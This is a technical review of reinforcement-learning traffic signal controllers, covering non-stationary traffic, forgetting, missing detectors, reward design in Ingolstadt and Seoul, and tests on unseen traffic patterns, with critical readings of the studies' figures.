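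In the balanced traffic pattern, a vehicle enters each of the eight streets every 3 seconds, or 1,200 an hour. In the unbalanced pattern, one enters each west–east street every 2 seconds (1,800 an hour) and each north–south street every 6 seconds (600 an hour). Both patterns total 9,600 vehicles an hour, so only the split between directions changes. The pattern switched every 20,000 time steps. The paper equates a time step with five seconds, but its schedule for reducing random exploration matches its graphs only if the steps on the graphs are single seconds. In that case, each pattern lasted about five and a half hours.

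The baseline was a fixed plan that gave each direction 35 seconds of green and 2 of yellow in a 74-second cycle. If a lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour, each street has a capacity of 2 × 1,800 × 35/74, or about 1,700 vehicles an hour. Balanced traffic uses 70% of this. Unbalanced traffic puts 1,800 vehicles an hour on each west–east street, about 100 more than it can serve, while the north–south streets use only 35% of their capacity. Even with a saturation flow of 1,900 vehicles an hour per lane, capacity would only match demand, so the west–east streets would still be saturated.

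The junctions have spare capacity. With 50 seconds of green for west–east traffic and 20 for north–south, the volume-to-capacity ratios would be 0.74 and 0.62. An engineer who knew about the change would need only a second signal plan. Actuated control, which Alegre and colleagues did not test, would probably produce a similar split automatically.

Each junction had a Q-learning agent with its own table of values. Every five seconds the agent held or changed the green, which had to last between 10 and 50 seconds. The reward was the change in accumulated waiting time, and the discount factor was 0.99. The researchers scored the whole grid at a given moment by adding up how long every vehicle approaching a signal had waited so far on its current road. The score is therefore a total, not an average wait per driver.

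After the switch, the score probably makes the fixed plan look better than it is. A 150-metre street with two lanes holds about 40 stopped cars, so 100 surplus vehicles an hour would fill it in under half an hour. SUMO would then hold later arrivals outside the grid, where this score does not count them.

### Frozen and continued learning

About 10,000 steps into the balanced pattern, total waiting was around 500 seconds with the learning agents and around 2,200 with the fixed plan. In one experiment, the researchers switched off learning and exploration when the traffic became unbalanced. Total waiting rose sharply and kept oscillating. Some of the old decisions still helped, since giving green to a congested approach is sensible under either pattern, but the agents had never learned how long to keep the light green in such unbalanced traffic.

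In the next experiment the agents kept learning and chose at random in one decision out of twenty. Those that observed both queue and density quickly returned to their earlier performance. (Density is the number of vehicles on an approach, moving or stopped, as a share of the number that would fit.) When the unbalanced pattern came back at step 60,000, their waiting times showed no disturbance.

Agents that observed only queues learned faster at first but settled at a higher level of waiting. They coped less well with the first switch, and their performance dropped again at step 60,000, when traffic returned to a pattern they had already spent five and a half hours in. Measuring queues in four levels instead of ten made this worse, and total waiting rose up to threefold when traffic switched back to balanced at step 40,000. Each of the four levels covers about ten cars on these streets, so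 the agents can't distinguish a queue of one from a queue of nine.

Alegre and colleagues conclude that better sensors may improve performance more than more sophisticated learning algorithms. Their results support this for small tables of values and two alternating traffic patterns. Continued learning also has a drawback that is easy to miss in simulation, because real drivers would have to wait through the agents' random choices. If one choice in twenty is random, each junction makes a random choice about every 100 seconds, and a grid of sixteen makes one about every six seconds.

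### Why the agents forgot

Suppose five vehicles are waiting on the west–east street and the agent could give the north–south street ten seconds of green. During that time, about three more vehicles will join the west–east street in balanced traffic, but five in unbalanced traffic. A queue-only agent looks up the same row of its table in both cases, so no value in that row can be right for both patterns.

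The learning rule then overwrites one answer with the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate. If the correct value is −20 in balanced traffic and −50 in unbalanced traffic, an estimate that starts at −20 reaches −47 after 22 updates. By then the old value makes up less than a tenth of the estimate, and the agent has to relearn it when balanced traffic returns. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) formalizes the problem by treating the arrival rate as a hidden part of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, so a change in arrivals makes the learned Q-values obsolete.

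Density helps because it counts the vehicles still approaching. The two patterns then fall mostly into different rows of the table, so the values learned for one are mostly unchanged while the other is running. But adding density also makes the table much larger. Two queues with ten levels each, two phases and roughly ten possible green durations make about 2,000 rows. Adding two densities raises that to about 200,000, though many of those combinations can never occur. An agent makes only about 4,000 decisions before the first switch, which explains why the queue-only agents learned faster.

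When the article later went through peer review, a reviewer objected that poor sensing only makes steady traffic look non-stationary to the agent, according to PeerJ's *Review History*. The reviewer is right, and the distinction affects the remedy. If the missing information exists on the street, a better detector or a memory of recent arrivals can supply it, and the agent does not need to relearn anything. In the article the journal published in 2021, Alegre and colleagues say that each traffic pattern is steady in itself and that the agents have no indicator of which one is running.

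A neural network does not store its answers in separate rows, so training on one situation can damage its answers for another that looks quite different. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in simulated car parking, with agents trained on four tasks in turn for 500,000 steps each. When PPO agents moved from perpendicular to diagonal bays, their success at perpendicular parking fell drastically. Agents using SAC, which stores past experience and continues to train on it, kept the older skill as long as enough old samples remained in storage. Parking is very different from signal timing, but many signal controllers also use PPO.

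### Missing detectors and neural networks

Newer evidence on sensing comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HALight*, who simulated two real road networks in Hangzhou. At the start of each simulated hour, their program switched off the readings from a random share of lanes and entered zeros instead. A zero is also the reading for an empty lane, so the agent again faces two situations that look alike. The average demand stayed the same, which separates the effect of poor sensing from the effect of changing traffic. These are average waiting times in seconds on the smaller network, which has nine junctions, at moderate demand:

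| Controller | No lanes missing | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| One Q-network shared by all junctions | 14.5 | 26.3 | 36.9 | 44.9 | did not converge |
| Shared Q-network with a pressure reward | 14.4 | 40.8 | 59.9 | did not converge | did not converge |
| Separate PPO actors, one critic | 14.4 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| HALight | 14.3 | 20.8 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 23.6 |

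The learning methods performed almost equally when every detector worked, but when data from a fifth of the lanes was missing, both shared Q-networks did worse than a fixed plan that needs no detectors. All the learned controllers had a recurrent layer, which gives them a memory of past observations, so memory alone did not solve the problem. HALight adds messages between neighbouring junctions, which can reveal traffic that a junction's own detectors miss.

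The simulation had no yellow light between phases, so changing phase took no time. This favours controllers that switch often, and the advantage over fixed timing would probably be smaller on a real street.

### Neighbours that are learning

The second source of change is the other agents. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this the "moving target problem". If an upstream neighbour lengthens its green from 20 to 40 seconds, the same number of vehicles arrives each hour, but in longer platoons with longer gaps between them, so the downstream agent's old timing no longer fits.

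Downstream junctions also affect upstream ones. When a downstream queue fills the whole link, which engineers call spillback, vehicles cannot leave the upstream junction even on green. An action that used to clear the upstream agent's queue then has no effect.

Alegre and colleagues observed that learning neighbours seemed to be only a minor obstacle in their grid, because the agents still reached good policies. They expected a clearer effect in more complex networks. Their grid was a favourable case because no vehicle turned. As long as queues stay bounded, the entry rates fix how many vehicles reach each junction per hour, and a neighbour's signals can change only when they arrive. The experiment also had no comparison in which the neighbours did not learn. The effect could be measured directly by training one agent while the other fifteen held their policies fixed, then repeating the training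 with all sixteen learning.

### Eleven rewards in Ingolstadt

In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2022), Koohy, Stein and colleagues at the University of Southampton looked for the effect on a more realistic network, a SUMO model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to real demand. Each junction had an independent deep Q-learning agent that observed the number of vehicles in each lane, their speeds, the queue and the total waiting time. The researchers compared eleven reward functions with their own implementation of MOVA, the British adaptive controller.

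They ran the experiment 20 times for each reward with normal traffic. That traffic did not saturate the network, so they repeated the experiment with a 50% chance of duplicating each car. The table gives the average waiting time per vehicle, with its standard error over the 20 runs.

| Reward | Wait, normal traffic (s) | Standard error | Wait, 1.5 times the traffic (s) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
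| Waiting time, relative to the longest wait | 28.8 | 4.5 | 174.4 | 36.6 |
| Waiting time | 33.6 | 5.6 | 185.5 | 36.1 |
| Longest wait × queue | 40.9 | 9.4 | 117.6 | 22.2 |
| Longest wait | 45.4 | 14.1 | 182.4 | 33.9 |
| Longest wait, here and at a neighbour | 50.5 | 12.2 | 337.1 | 42.1 |
| Queue squared | 63.2 | 14.3 | 328.8 | 45.8 |
| Queue | 66.6 | 11.4 | 320.4 | 25.8 |
| *MOVA* | 163.0 | 6.1 | 219.6 | 3.7 |
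| Pressure | 274.8 | 30.0 | 652.3 | 38.3 |
| Pressure squared | 582.6 | 39.5 | 891.5 | 42.0 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 43.9 | 1,380.3 | 38.1 |
| Average speed, relative to the fastest vehicle | 1,359.7 | 47.1 | 1,392.8 | 43.3 |

Seven rewards beat MOVA in normal traffic but only four did in heavy traffic, and all four include waiting time. Koohy and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded only for short queues keeps serving the busiest direction while a few cars on the side road wait very long. Including the longest wait in the reward discourages this. In heavy traffic, the middle half of the runs with the combined reward (longest wait × queue) had averages between 73 and 108 seconds, compared with 214 to 228 for MOVA.

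Koohy and colleagues also conclude that rewards that include waiting time gave neighbouring agents the most predictable traffic, and that this allowed the network to serve more vehicles. The evidence for this is weak. They inferred predictability from how little the results varied between runs, and did not measure how regularly vehicles arrived at each junction. Even the variation between runs gives mixed support. In heavy traffic, results for the combined reward varied least among the learned controllers, but results for the other four waiting-time rewards all varied more than those for the plain queue reward. MOVA's results varied far less than those of any learned controller.

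The averages also hide some failures. In normal traffic, the best four rewards all had a median wait of 20 to 21 seconds, but their means ranged from 29 to 45 seconds, so most runs ended with similar waits and a few with much longer ones. The researchers note that SUMO's output also left out vehicles that had not finished their trips.

MOVA's 163 seconds in normal traffic is surprisingly poor for a widely used system. MOVA is designed mainly for isolated junctions and depends on careful setup, so the result may reflect the implementation more than how MOVA performs on real roads.

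### Do the findings on waiting time conflict?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, also argue that waiting time can mislead a learning agent because it rises with load. To address this, they trained the agents only on peak-hour volume and varied the turning movements rather than the volume. They kept waiting time in the reward, along with travel time, speed and throughput.

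The Ingolstadt results are compatible with this argument. Koohy and colleagues treated the two traffic levels as separate experiments, so no agent faced light traffic in one episode and heavy traffic in the next. Their agents also observed much more than the Manchester agents did, including the total waiting time, which let them predict much of the load-driven part of the reward.

"Waiting time" also meant different things in the two studies. The Manchester reward counted only the time vehicles had stood since the last decision. The Southampton reward summed every vehicle's total wait so far at each step, so it penalised long waits more heavily. The Southampton reward sets the same goal that Alegre and colleagues gave their agents, by the algebra given earlier for the change in waiting time.

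The two findings therefore do not contradict each other, but neither study shows what would happen in Ingolstadt if the same agents trained on both traffic levels.

Average speed was the best reward in Manchester, but in Ingolstadt, agents trained on it left vehicles waiting for more than 20 minutes on average. Koohy and colleagues speculate that this happened because neighbouring agents were also learning. An upstream signal largely controls the flow into a junction, so the agent there cannot identify the cause of a low reward. The problem is worst at junctions with little traffic.

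A simpler possible explanation is that the speed reward scores an empty junction as badly as a jammed one. Average speed is undefined when no vehicle is present, and the program may record it as zero. The Manchester junction was busy enough for this to matter little, but quiet junctions in a real network are often empty. Training a single Ingolstadt agent on the speed reward, with fixed timing at every other signal, would help distinguish the two explanations.

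### Indirect measurements since 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, argue that neighbouring junctions matter only when queues spill back. They offer a proof that, without spillback, independent agents can do as well as one central controller. The proof assumes that each junction's next state depends only on its own state and action, so the joint Q-value is the sum of the junctions' separate Q-values. But this assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and it fails on an ordinary road, where the upstream green determines when vehicles reach the next signal.

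Their experiment is more informative. They simulated two junctions 300 metres apart and compared independent Q-learning with a joint network that adjusts the links between the junctions according to whether spillback is occurring. After 600 episodes at the highest rate of spillback, the joint network's penalty was about 18,000, one-seventh lower than the independent agents' 21,000, which suggests that coordination helps in congestion. But the result is hard to build on because the paper gives opposite versions of its update rule in the algorithm and the analysis.

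Independent learning has performed well on larger networks. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) tested controllers on simulated networks of 12, 16 and 48 junctions in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Its new method served 33% more vehicles on average than MAPPO, a version of PPO with centralised training, but only 4% more than PPO agents that learned independently. The paper attributes this to a traffic environment that is "largely independent", since distant signals have little influence and their effects arrive late. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of centralised training, because the MAPPO agents all shared one actor network, which may work poorly for junctions with different traffic, and the rewards also included penalties for breaking timing rules.

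The HALight experiments contain a closer test. One comparison method, HAPPO, updates the agents one after another and corrects each update for the policy changes that earlier agents have just made. Another updates all the agents at once. If simultaneous learning were a serious problem, HAPPO should do better. With every detector working, average waits on the nine-junction network at moderate demand were 14.4 seconds under both methods. On the 16-junction network at high demand, they were 27.4 seconds under HAPPO and 26.6 seconds under the other method.

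When 40% of lane readings were missing on that larger network, sequential updating did far worse, at 94.9 seconds against 39.9. Hu and colleagues suggest that each agent's uncertainty carried over into later updates. The correction covers only changes within one round of training, so we cannot rule out from this comparison that slower drift in the neighbours' policies causes problems. The result is consistent with Alegre and colleagues' view that poor sensing does more damage than having neighbours that are learning.

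Researchers often try to reduce this effect through parameter sharing, in which all the agents update a single policy network and so change together. *CoordLight* (2026) notes that agents trained this way still tend to pursue their own rewards greedily and neglect their effect on others. In *Multiple intersections traffic signal control based on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Yang (2023) divided the reward according to each agent's estimated contribution, which reduced average travel time. Yang also changed the training objective to account for how far each agent's policy had moved from its earlier versions, which reduced the variation in travel time.

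A simpler approach is to let each agent observe its neighbours' traffic. Huang and colleagues simulated five closely spaced signals on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. In the peak hour, average travel time was 266 seconds when each agent observed only its own junction and 250 seconds when it also observed the adjacent junctions. When each agent observed the whole corridor, the average was 262 seconds, so most of the improvement was lost.

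The value of coordination also varies between networks. In the normal-traffic tests of *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), independent Q-learning had an average travel time of 243 seconds on a network covering part of Ingolstadt, compared with 295 seconds for fixed timing. On a corridor in Cologne, a method in which higher-level agents coordinate groups of signals had the shortest average travel time, 88 seconds.

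## A trained controller tested on traffic patterns it has not seen

Koohy and colleagues trained new agents for each traffic level in Ingolstadt and tested them only at that level. A road authority would more likely install a trained policy and leave it running as traffic changed. Kwesiga and colleagues tested how well such a policy works under changed traffic at their simulated four-armed junction.

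The main street runs east–west, with two through lanes and a left-turn lane in each direction. The cross street has one through lane and one left-turn lane each way. There are no right turns, and left turns have their own green, which makes eight movements. North American controllers arrange these movements in two rings of four phases, with one phase from each ring active at a time. Both rings must finish their main-street phases before either can start a cross-street phase. If the westbound left-turn queue clears first, for example, the controller can release the eastbound through traffic while the eastbound left turn continues. Many earlier studies gave their agents only a few phases in a fixed order, which is easier to learn but lacks this flexibility.

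The researchers created six traffic patterns, A to F. They trained one model on pattern A alone and another on A, B and C, and kept D, E and F for testing. The one-pattern model stabilized within about 500 simulated hours and the three-pattern model after about 1,250, though training continued to 5,000. Each test consisted of ten two-hour runs, and the researchers discarded the first 15 minutes of each run. For every test pattern, they also retimed the actuated controller with Synchro, a standard signal-timing program, and gave it detectors on all movements.

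### How different two patterns are

To compare patterns, Kwesiga and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing. Each pattern is a table of the vehicles per hour travelling from each origin to each destination. In its basic form, without two small constants that prevent division by zero, the index for tables x and y is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

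where μ is the average of a table's entries, σ² is their variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two tables. The left-hand bracket falls below 1 when the average volumes differ. The right-hand bracket falls below 1 when the busy entries in one table are not the busy entries in the other, or when the entries are more spread out in one than in the other. Dissimilarity is 1 − SSIM, so identical patterns score 0. The largest value among the six patterns is 0.603, between A and D.

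If every flow grows by the same factor k, both brackets equal 2k/(1 + k²). A 15% increase in all traffic gives a dissimilarity of only 0.02, and even a doubling gives 0.36. Changes in direction can give much higher values. Suppose 800 vehicles an hour drive east, 400 west, 300 north and 300 south. If the eastbound and westbound figures swap, the formula gives a dissimilarity of 0.94 for these four flows.

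However, that swap would barely change the signal timing needed. Eastbound and westbound through traffic can share a green, which must still be long enough for the 800 vehicles in the busier direction. The index does not account for which movements conflict, so it is a rough guide to how hard a new pattern will be.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar traffic

On pattern A, which was familiar from training, both models reduced average delay on all eight movements, by between 11% and 32% compared with actuated control. The main-street through movements improved least, by 11% to 14%. They have two lanes each and probably carry the most vehicles, so the reduction for the average driver is likely to be closer to 11% than to 32%. The model trained on three patterns was a few percentage points worse than the other model on two of the left turns and about the same elsewhere.

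| Test pattern | Dissimilarity from A | Dissimilarity from the nearest of A, B and C | One-pattern model | Three-pattern model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Less delay than actuated control on every movement | Less delay than actuated control on every movement |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay than actuated control on most movements, but not westbound through | Much the same as the one-pattern model |
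| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Worse than the three-pattern model on most of the busier movements | Slightly worse than the one-pattern model on the quiet left turns |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay than actuated control on eastbound through and left-turn traffic | Less delay than actuated control on most movements, slightly more on the quiet left turns |

The abstract says that the three-pattern model beat actuated control "consistently" on highly dissimilar traffic, but in the detailed results it did so on most movements rather than all. The results also cover fewer distinct situations than they appear to in the table, because D and F differ by only 0.103 and are almost the same test.

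Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that diverse training made the policy more robust. That is plausible, but pattern B is also much closer to D than A is, so the three-pattern model did not have to generalize as far. Training another model on B alone and testing it on D would show how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from training on a similar pattern. Repeating the training would also show how much results vary between training runs. The researchers describe a single trained policy for each model, and their ten test runs measure only the variation caused by random arrivals.

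The one-pattern model's failure on eastbound traffic has two likely causes. Pattern D may have produced combinations of queues that were rare in training, so the neural network had to extrapolate. It may also have produced familiar queues that then developed differently than in training, because more vehicles were on their way from the west. An actuated controller is less affected by either problem because it reacts directly to arrivals, and in this test its timings already suited pattern D.

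### Quiet left turns

The abstract also omits that, in pattern D, drivers making the northbound and southbound left turns had slightly more delay under the three-pattern model than under actuated control. Each of these turns carried 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute the extra delay to the reward, which sums delay over all vehicles. If 60 drivers each wait 20 seconds longer, total delay rises by 1,200 vehicle-seconds an hour, but saving 2 seconds for each of 800 drivers on a through movement reduces it by 1,600. A policy that minimises total delay will therefore lengthen the wait for the 60 drivers to shorten it for the 800.

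The extra delay was small, perhaps because the reward uses each vehicle's total delay so far. A driver who has lost two minutes adds four times as much to the penalty at each decision as a driver who has lost 30 seconds. Rewards that only count vehicles do not give this extra weight to long delays. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, point out that if the north–south road is saturated and the east–west road is nearly empty, an agent rewarded for each vehicle served gets the most reward by keeping the north–south light green permanently. *Beyond static snapshots* describes the same bias towards main roads and adds a penalty for waiting time to counter it.

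As a remedy, Yan and colleagues give the agent a reward of T^η for each vehicle that passes the signal, where T is the vehicle's travel time on the approach. When η is 0, every vehicle counts equally. At 0.25, the value that worked best across their traffic levels, a vehicle that has taken 16 times as long counts twice as much. If η is too large, the agent gets more reward by keeping a car waiting, because the reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it. To prevent this, η must be less than ln γ / ln(T/(T + 1)). For a car that has spent 30 seconds on the approach, with γ at 0.99 per second, the limit is about 0.31.

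In *Effects analysis of reward functions on reinforcement learning for traffic signal control*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2022) compared reward functions at two simulated junctions in Seoul. When they rewarded the agent for reducing average delay per vehicle, it gave most of the green time at Daechi Station to two busy through movements, and queues grew on quieter ones. They next divided each movement's delay and volume by its number of lanes, so that wide roads no longer dominated. A further version added a bonus for spreading delay more evenly among the eight movements.

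At the other junction, Dogok Station, average queues in the heavier traffic were 114 metres with the plain reward, 77 with the per-lane version and 71 with the bonus. The standard deviation fell more sharply, from 61 metres to 22 and then 18. Both the average and the worst-served movements therefore improved, which suggests that correcting a badly weighted reward can improve both fairness and efficiency. However, the bonus is highest when every movement has the same total delay. If one movement carries 60 vehicles and another 600, equal totals mean ten times as much delay for each driver on the quieter movement.

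Lee and colleagues also report that these differences depended on relaxing a safety rule. At the real junctions, green lights for through traffic last at least 40 seconds so that pedestrians can cross. With that minimum, the rewards differed by less than 3%, so they cut it to 20 seconds for the comparison.

### Traffic too light or too heavy to include

Kwesiga and colleagues chose patterns with a volume-to-capacity ratio between 0.5 and 1.05 so that differences between controllers would show. Below 0.5, they argue, minimum green times largely determine the timing, which leaves little for any controller to adjust. When demand is well above capacity, most phases run to their maximum green, and both learned and actuated control behave much like a fixed plan.

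This is a sensible way to compare two controllers, but it means the 11–32% savings come from the conditions most favourable to adaptive timing. The tests leave out overnight traffic, the worst peaks of the year, and the hour after a peak when an oversized queue has to clear. Each test also used one traffic pattern throughout, so none showed how the policy handles a change from one pattern to another.

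Yan and colleagues tested a single agent trained on random traffic over a much wider range, from 500 to 5,500 vehicles an hour. They compared it with fixed-time plans and max pressure, tuning both separately for each of 150 one-hour tests. In the middle of the range, the agent could improve average travel time by more than 20% over max pressure and more than 40% over the fixed-time plans. The improvement was small near 1,000 and 5,000 vehicles an hour, which supports the reasoning behind the 0.5–1.05 range.

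However, travel time covers only vehicles that got through. In the heaviest traffic, the agent served 86% of vehicles in the hour, compared with 82% for max pressure and 78% for a plan with equal greens. At 5,000 vehicles an hour, the gap between the agent and max pressure is more than 200 vehicles. Average travel time may therefore miss important differences between controllers in oversaturated traffic.

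The difference can also go the other way. *LightSim* (2026), which introduces a fast simulator that models traffic as a flow, compares a Q-learning agent with a fixed plan at three levels of demand:

| Volume-to-capacity ratio | Vehicles served, agent | Vehicles served, fixed plan | Final queue, agent | Final queue, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4,247 | 4,246 | 17 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 5,998 | 5,509 | 58 | 158 |
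| 1.3 | 5,769 | 6,070 | 180 | 287 |

At the 1.3 level, the agent served 301 fewer vehicles than the fixed plan but finished with a queue 107 vehicles shorter. If both controllers faced the same arrivals, the agent's served and queued vehicles add up to about 400 fewer than the fixed plan's. The missing vehicles may have been waiting outside the simulated roads, where a queue-based reward does not count them. The agent also served fewer vehicles at 1.3 than at 1.0, a warning sign that its better queue score does not show. The paper does not make clear whether the same policy ran at all three levels or each level had its own.

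### Scaling the volume

Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) tested smaller changes in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta, using turning counts from one evening peak and driver behaviour calibrated with drone video. Each junction had its own PPO agent, and the critics used data from the whole corridor during training. They compared the agents with the city's coordinated actuated plan, run in the same controller software as the real signals.

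On the traffic used for training, the agents cut travel time by 2% in the direction that the city's plan favours and by 24% in the other. The researchers then tested them with all volumes raised by 5% and with all volumes lowered by 10%, keeping the proportions between origins and destinations fixed. The agents still outperformed the city's plan in both tests. The SSIM formula gives dissimilarities of about 0.002 and 0.011 for these changes, far smaller than 0.603.

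A 5% increase can still matter near capacity, where delay rises steeply. The researchers stopped at 5% because some of the Atlanta junctions were already close to capacity. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how the controller handles an ordinary busy evening, but it gives almost no evidence about how it handles traffic from a new direction.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road using hourly counts from sensors in the road. The phases ran in a fixed order, and a PPO agent set the length of each green between 15 and 60 seconds. Alsaqabi raised and lowered traffic volumes by 15%, and separately trained an agent on weekdays and tested it on Friday and Saturday, when commuter traffic is lighter and the peaks come at different times. The table gives the average stopped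 time per vehicle, in seconds.

| Traffic | Fixed-time | "Actuated" rule | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 50.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
| Volume −15% | 43.3 | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| Volume +15% | 52.1 | 46.8 | 29.4 |
| Friday | 44.5 | 34.7 | 25.9 |
| Saturday | 48.6 | 40.2 | 26.6 |

The weekend results are more interesting because the distribution of traffic over the day changed as well as its volume. However, these results are 24-hour averages, which combine a difficult peak with many easy hours. About 36,000 vehicles used the junction in a day, or 1,500 an hour on average, and 15% more traffic raised stopped time under the agent by only 8%.

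The "actuated" rule is also weaker than ordinary actuated control, which ends the green soon after the last car has passed. This rule sets the whole green in advance, at 15 seconds plus up to 45 more in proportion to the queue, reaching the maximum at 50 stopped vehicles. Ten waiting cars therefore get 24 seconds, even if they are spread over several lanes and clear in less than half that time. The 34% advantage over this rule in nominal traffic is so not comparable with an advantage over an actuated controller timed in Synchro.

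### A surge from one direction

Older experiments made larger changes to the traffic on single approaches. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated a junction with real morning traffic and then multiplied the flow from the north by 2.5 for two hours, as if a concert had just ended. Average travel times were much longer under an agent trained only on the ordinary morning than under one trained on the surge. The first agent's results were also erratic, with extremely long travel times in some runs.

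Rodrigues and Azevedo also trained a separate agent for each kind of traffic. Compared with actuated control, the agent's travel time was 33% shorter on the ordinary morning, 23% shorter when traffic heading for an event doubled, 4% shorter in the surge after the event, and 3% shorter when all volumes were cut by 30%. Each agent was tested on the kind of traffic it was trained on, so the smaller gains reflect less room for this kind of agent to improve on actuated control, rather than a failure to generalise. The same could be true of pattern D, but Kwesiga and colleagues had no model trained on D to show how much improvement was possible.

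Muresan, Fu and Pan (2019), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also simulated an evening surge on a minor street. Across all their simulated traffic, average delay was 32% lower with the agent than with actuated control. But their junction had only two phases and no turning traffic, so the agent only had to give more green time to the road with extra vehicles. At a junction with eight movements, a surge can also change which phases should run together and in what order.

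### The claim of five times the training demand

In *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021) compared several learned controllers with MOVA and with Surtrac, a commercial system in which each junction schedules the groups of vehicles it expects. They claim that their agents outperformed commercial systems at demand five times higher than any in training.

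The reported traffic volumes do not match a fivefold increase over training demand. The agents trained on a steady 400 vehicles an hour in each incoming lane. The first test junction had four lanes, for a training total of 1,600 vehicles an hour, and its test peaks reached 3,000 vehicles an hour for six minutes at a time, or 1.9 times the training level. The other two test junctions had twelve lanes and a training total of 4,800, but their peaks reached only about 4,500, slightly less than in training. Five times the training demand would be 2,000 vehicles an hour in every lane, which no controller could have served for long because a typical lane cannot discharge that many even if its light never turns red.

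At 1.9 times the training traffic volume, average delay was about 10 seconds per vehicle with the best learned agent, 13 with MOVA and 14 with Surtrac, but another learned agent did slightly worse than MOVA. On the twelve-lane junctions, the agents cut delay by 40% to 57% compared with MOVA, but those tests did not exceed the training volume. Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues add that they used a standard configuration of MOVA, which has many settings that an engineer would normally adjust for the site. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the agents could handle short peaks than that they would beat a well-tuned MOVA.

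### What the rival controller was prepared for

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how well the comparison controller suited the test traffic. On pattern D, the one-pattern model faced an actuated controller that engineers had, in effect, timed for that pattern. In Atlanta, the learned agents had the advantage because they had trained on the counts from a particular evening, while the city's plan was presumably designed for a typical one, as Kwesiga and colleagues acknowledge.

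Neither arrangement matches an unexpected event, in which the actuated controller would also be running timings meant for ordinary traffic. The relevant test would be to time an actuated controller and train an agent for pattern A, then run both on pattern D. The one-pattern model might win, because actuated timings also become outdated. For example, a maximum green chosen for a quiet approach can end before a much longer queue clears. Rodrigues and Azevedo came closest to this test, since their actuated controller kept its default settings throughout, but they plot the unprepared agent only against another learning agent. For a predictable change, such as the evening peak, the agent should be compared with retimed signals, because cities already store separate plans for different times of day.

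Performance also depends on how the traffic changes. When volume rises but the proportions stay fixed, queues lengthen but the same movements remain the busiest, so an agent can often keep using what it has learned. A change in the direction of traffic can make a previously minor movement the busiest.

Of the tests above, only those in Atlanta and Seoul involved neighbouring learned signals. The Atlanta experiment changed the traffic very little, and Lee and colleagues aimed to compare rewards rather than vary how far the traffic differed from training. The frozen agents in Alegre and colleagues' grid faced a large change in traffic direction, but were not compared with actuated control. A test on the Atlanta model could combine a large change of direction with a comparison against a retimed coordinated plan. It would also show whether a poor decision at one junction affects only that junction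 or sends an unfamiliar traffic pattern to the next. Researchers can prepare agents for such changes by randomising the training traffic or searching for the worst cases.

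## Training against varied and worst-case traffic

An agent that always trains on the same traffic can do well by memorising green times that suit that traffic, but those times stop working when the traffic changes. Randomly varying the training traffic makes this harder. Worst-case training instead concentrates on the traffic that the current policy handles worst.

### Random turning ratios in Taoyuan

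Huang and colleagues used random variation on their five-signal road in Taoyuan, changing the turning movements but not the volume. At the start of each episode, their program changes every turning ratio r by a random percentage, then rescales the ratios so that they add up to 1:

r′ₘ = rₘ(1 + εₘ) / Σ rₖ(1 + εₖ)

Each ε is a random number between −δ and δ. If 20% of the vehicles on an approach turn left, 70% go straight and 10% turn right, then with δ at 0.5 the left-turn share can be anywhere from 8% to 43%. Huang and colleagues do not report their value of δ. The number of vehicles entering at each end of the road stays the same, so this method cannot produce a surge from a new direction.

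The phases run in a fixed order. Before each green, the agent adjusts that green's previous length by 0, ±1, ±2, ±4 or ±8 seconds, within a minimum and a maximum. The small steps allow fine adjustment, and the large ones let the agent respond quickly to a surge in traffic. Each agent observes its own junction and the adjacent ones, while the critic uses data from all five junctions during training.

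The agents trained on traffic from 9 to 10 in the morning, about 4,800 vehicles an hour. The only unseen traffic in the tests came from 9 to 10 at night, when the volume was about 1,800. Huang and colleagues compared the agents with max pressure and with a fixed-time plan designed for green waves, but not with actuated control. These are average times in seconds:

| Controller | Travel time, morning | Waiting time, morning | Travel time, night | Waiting time, night |
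|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 383.9 | 352.9 | 129.2 | 50.7 |
| Max pressure | 265.8 | 285.9 | 126.6 | 46.0 |
| Agents trained on fixed turning ratios | 249.5 | 215.5 | 130.3 | 50.0 |
| Agents trained on random turning ratios | 230.6 | 231.0 | 124.4 | 44.1 |

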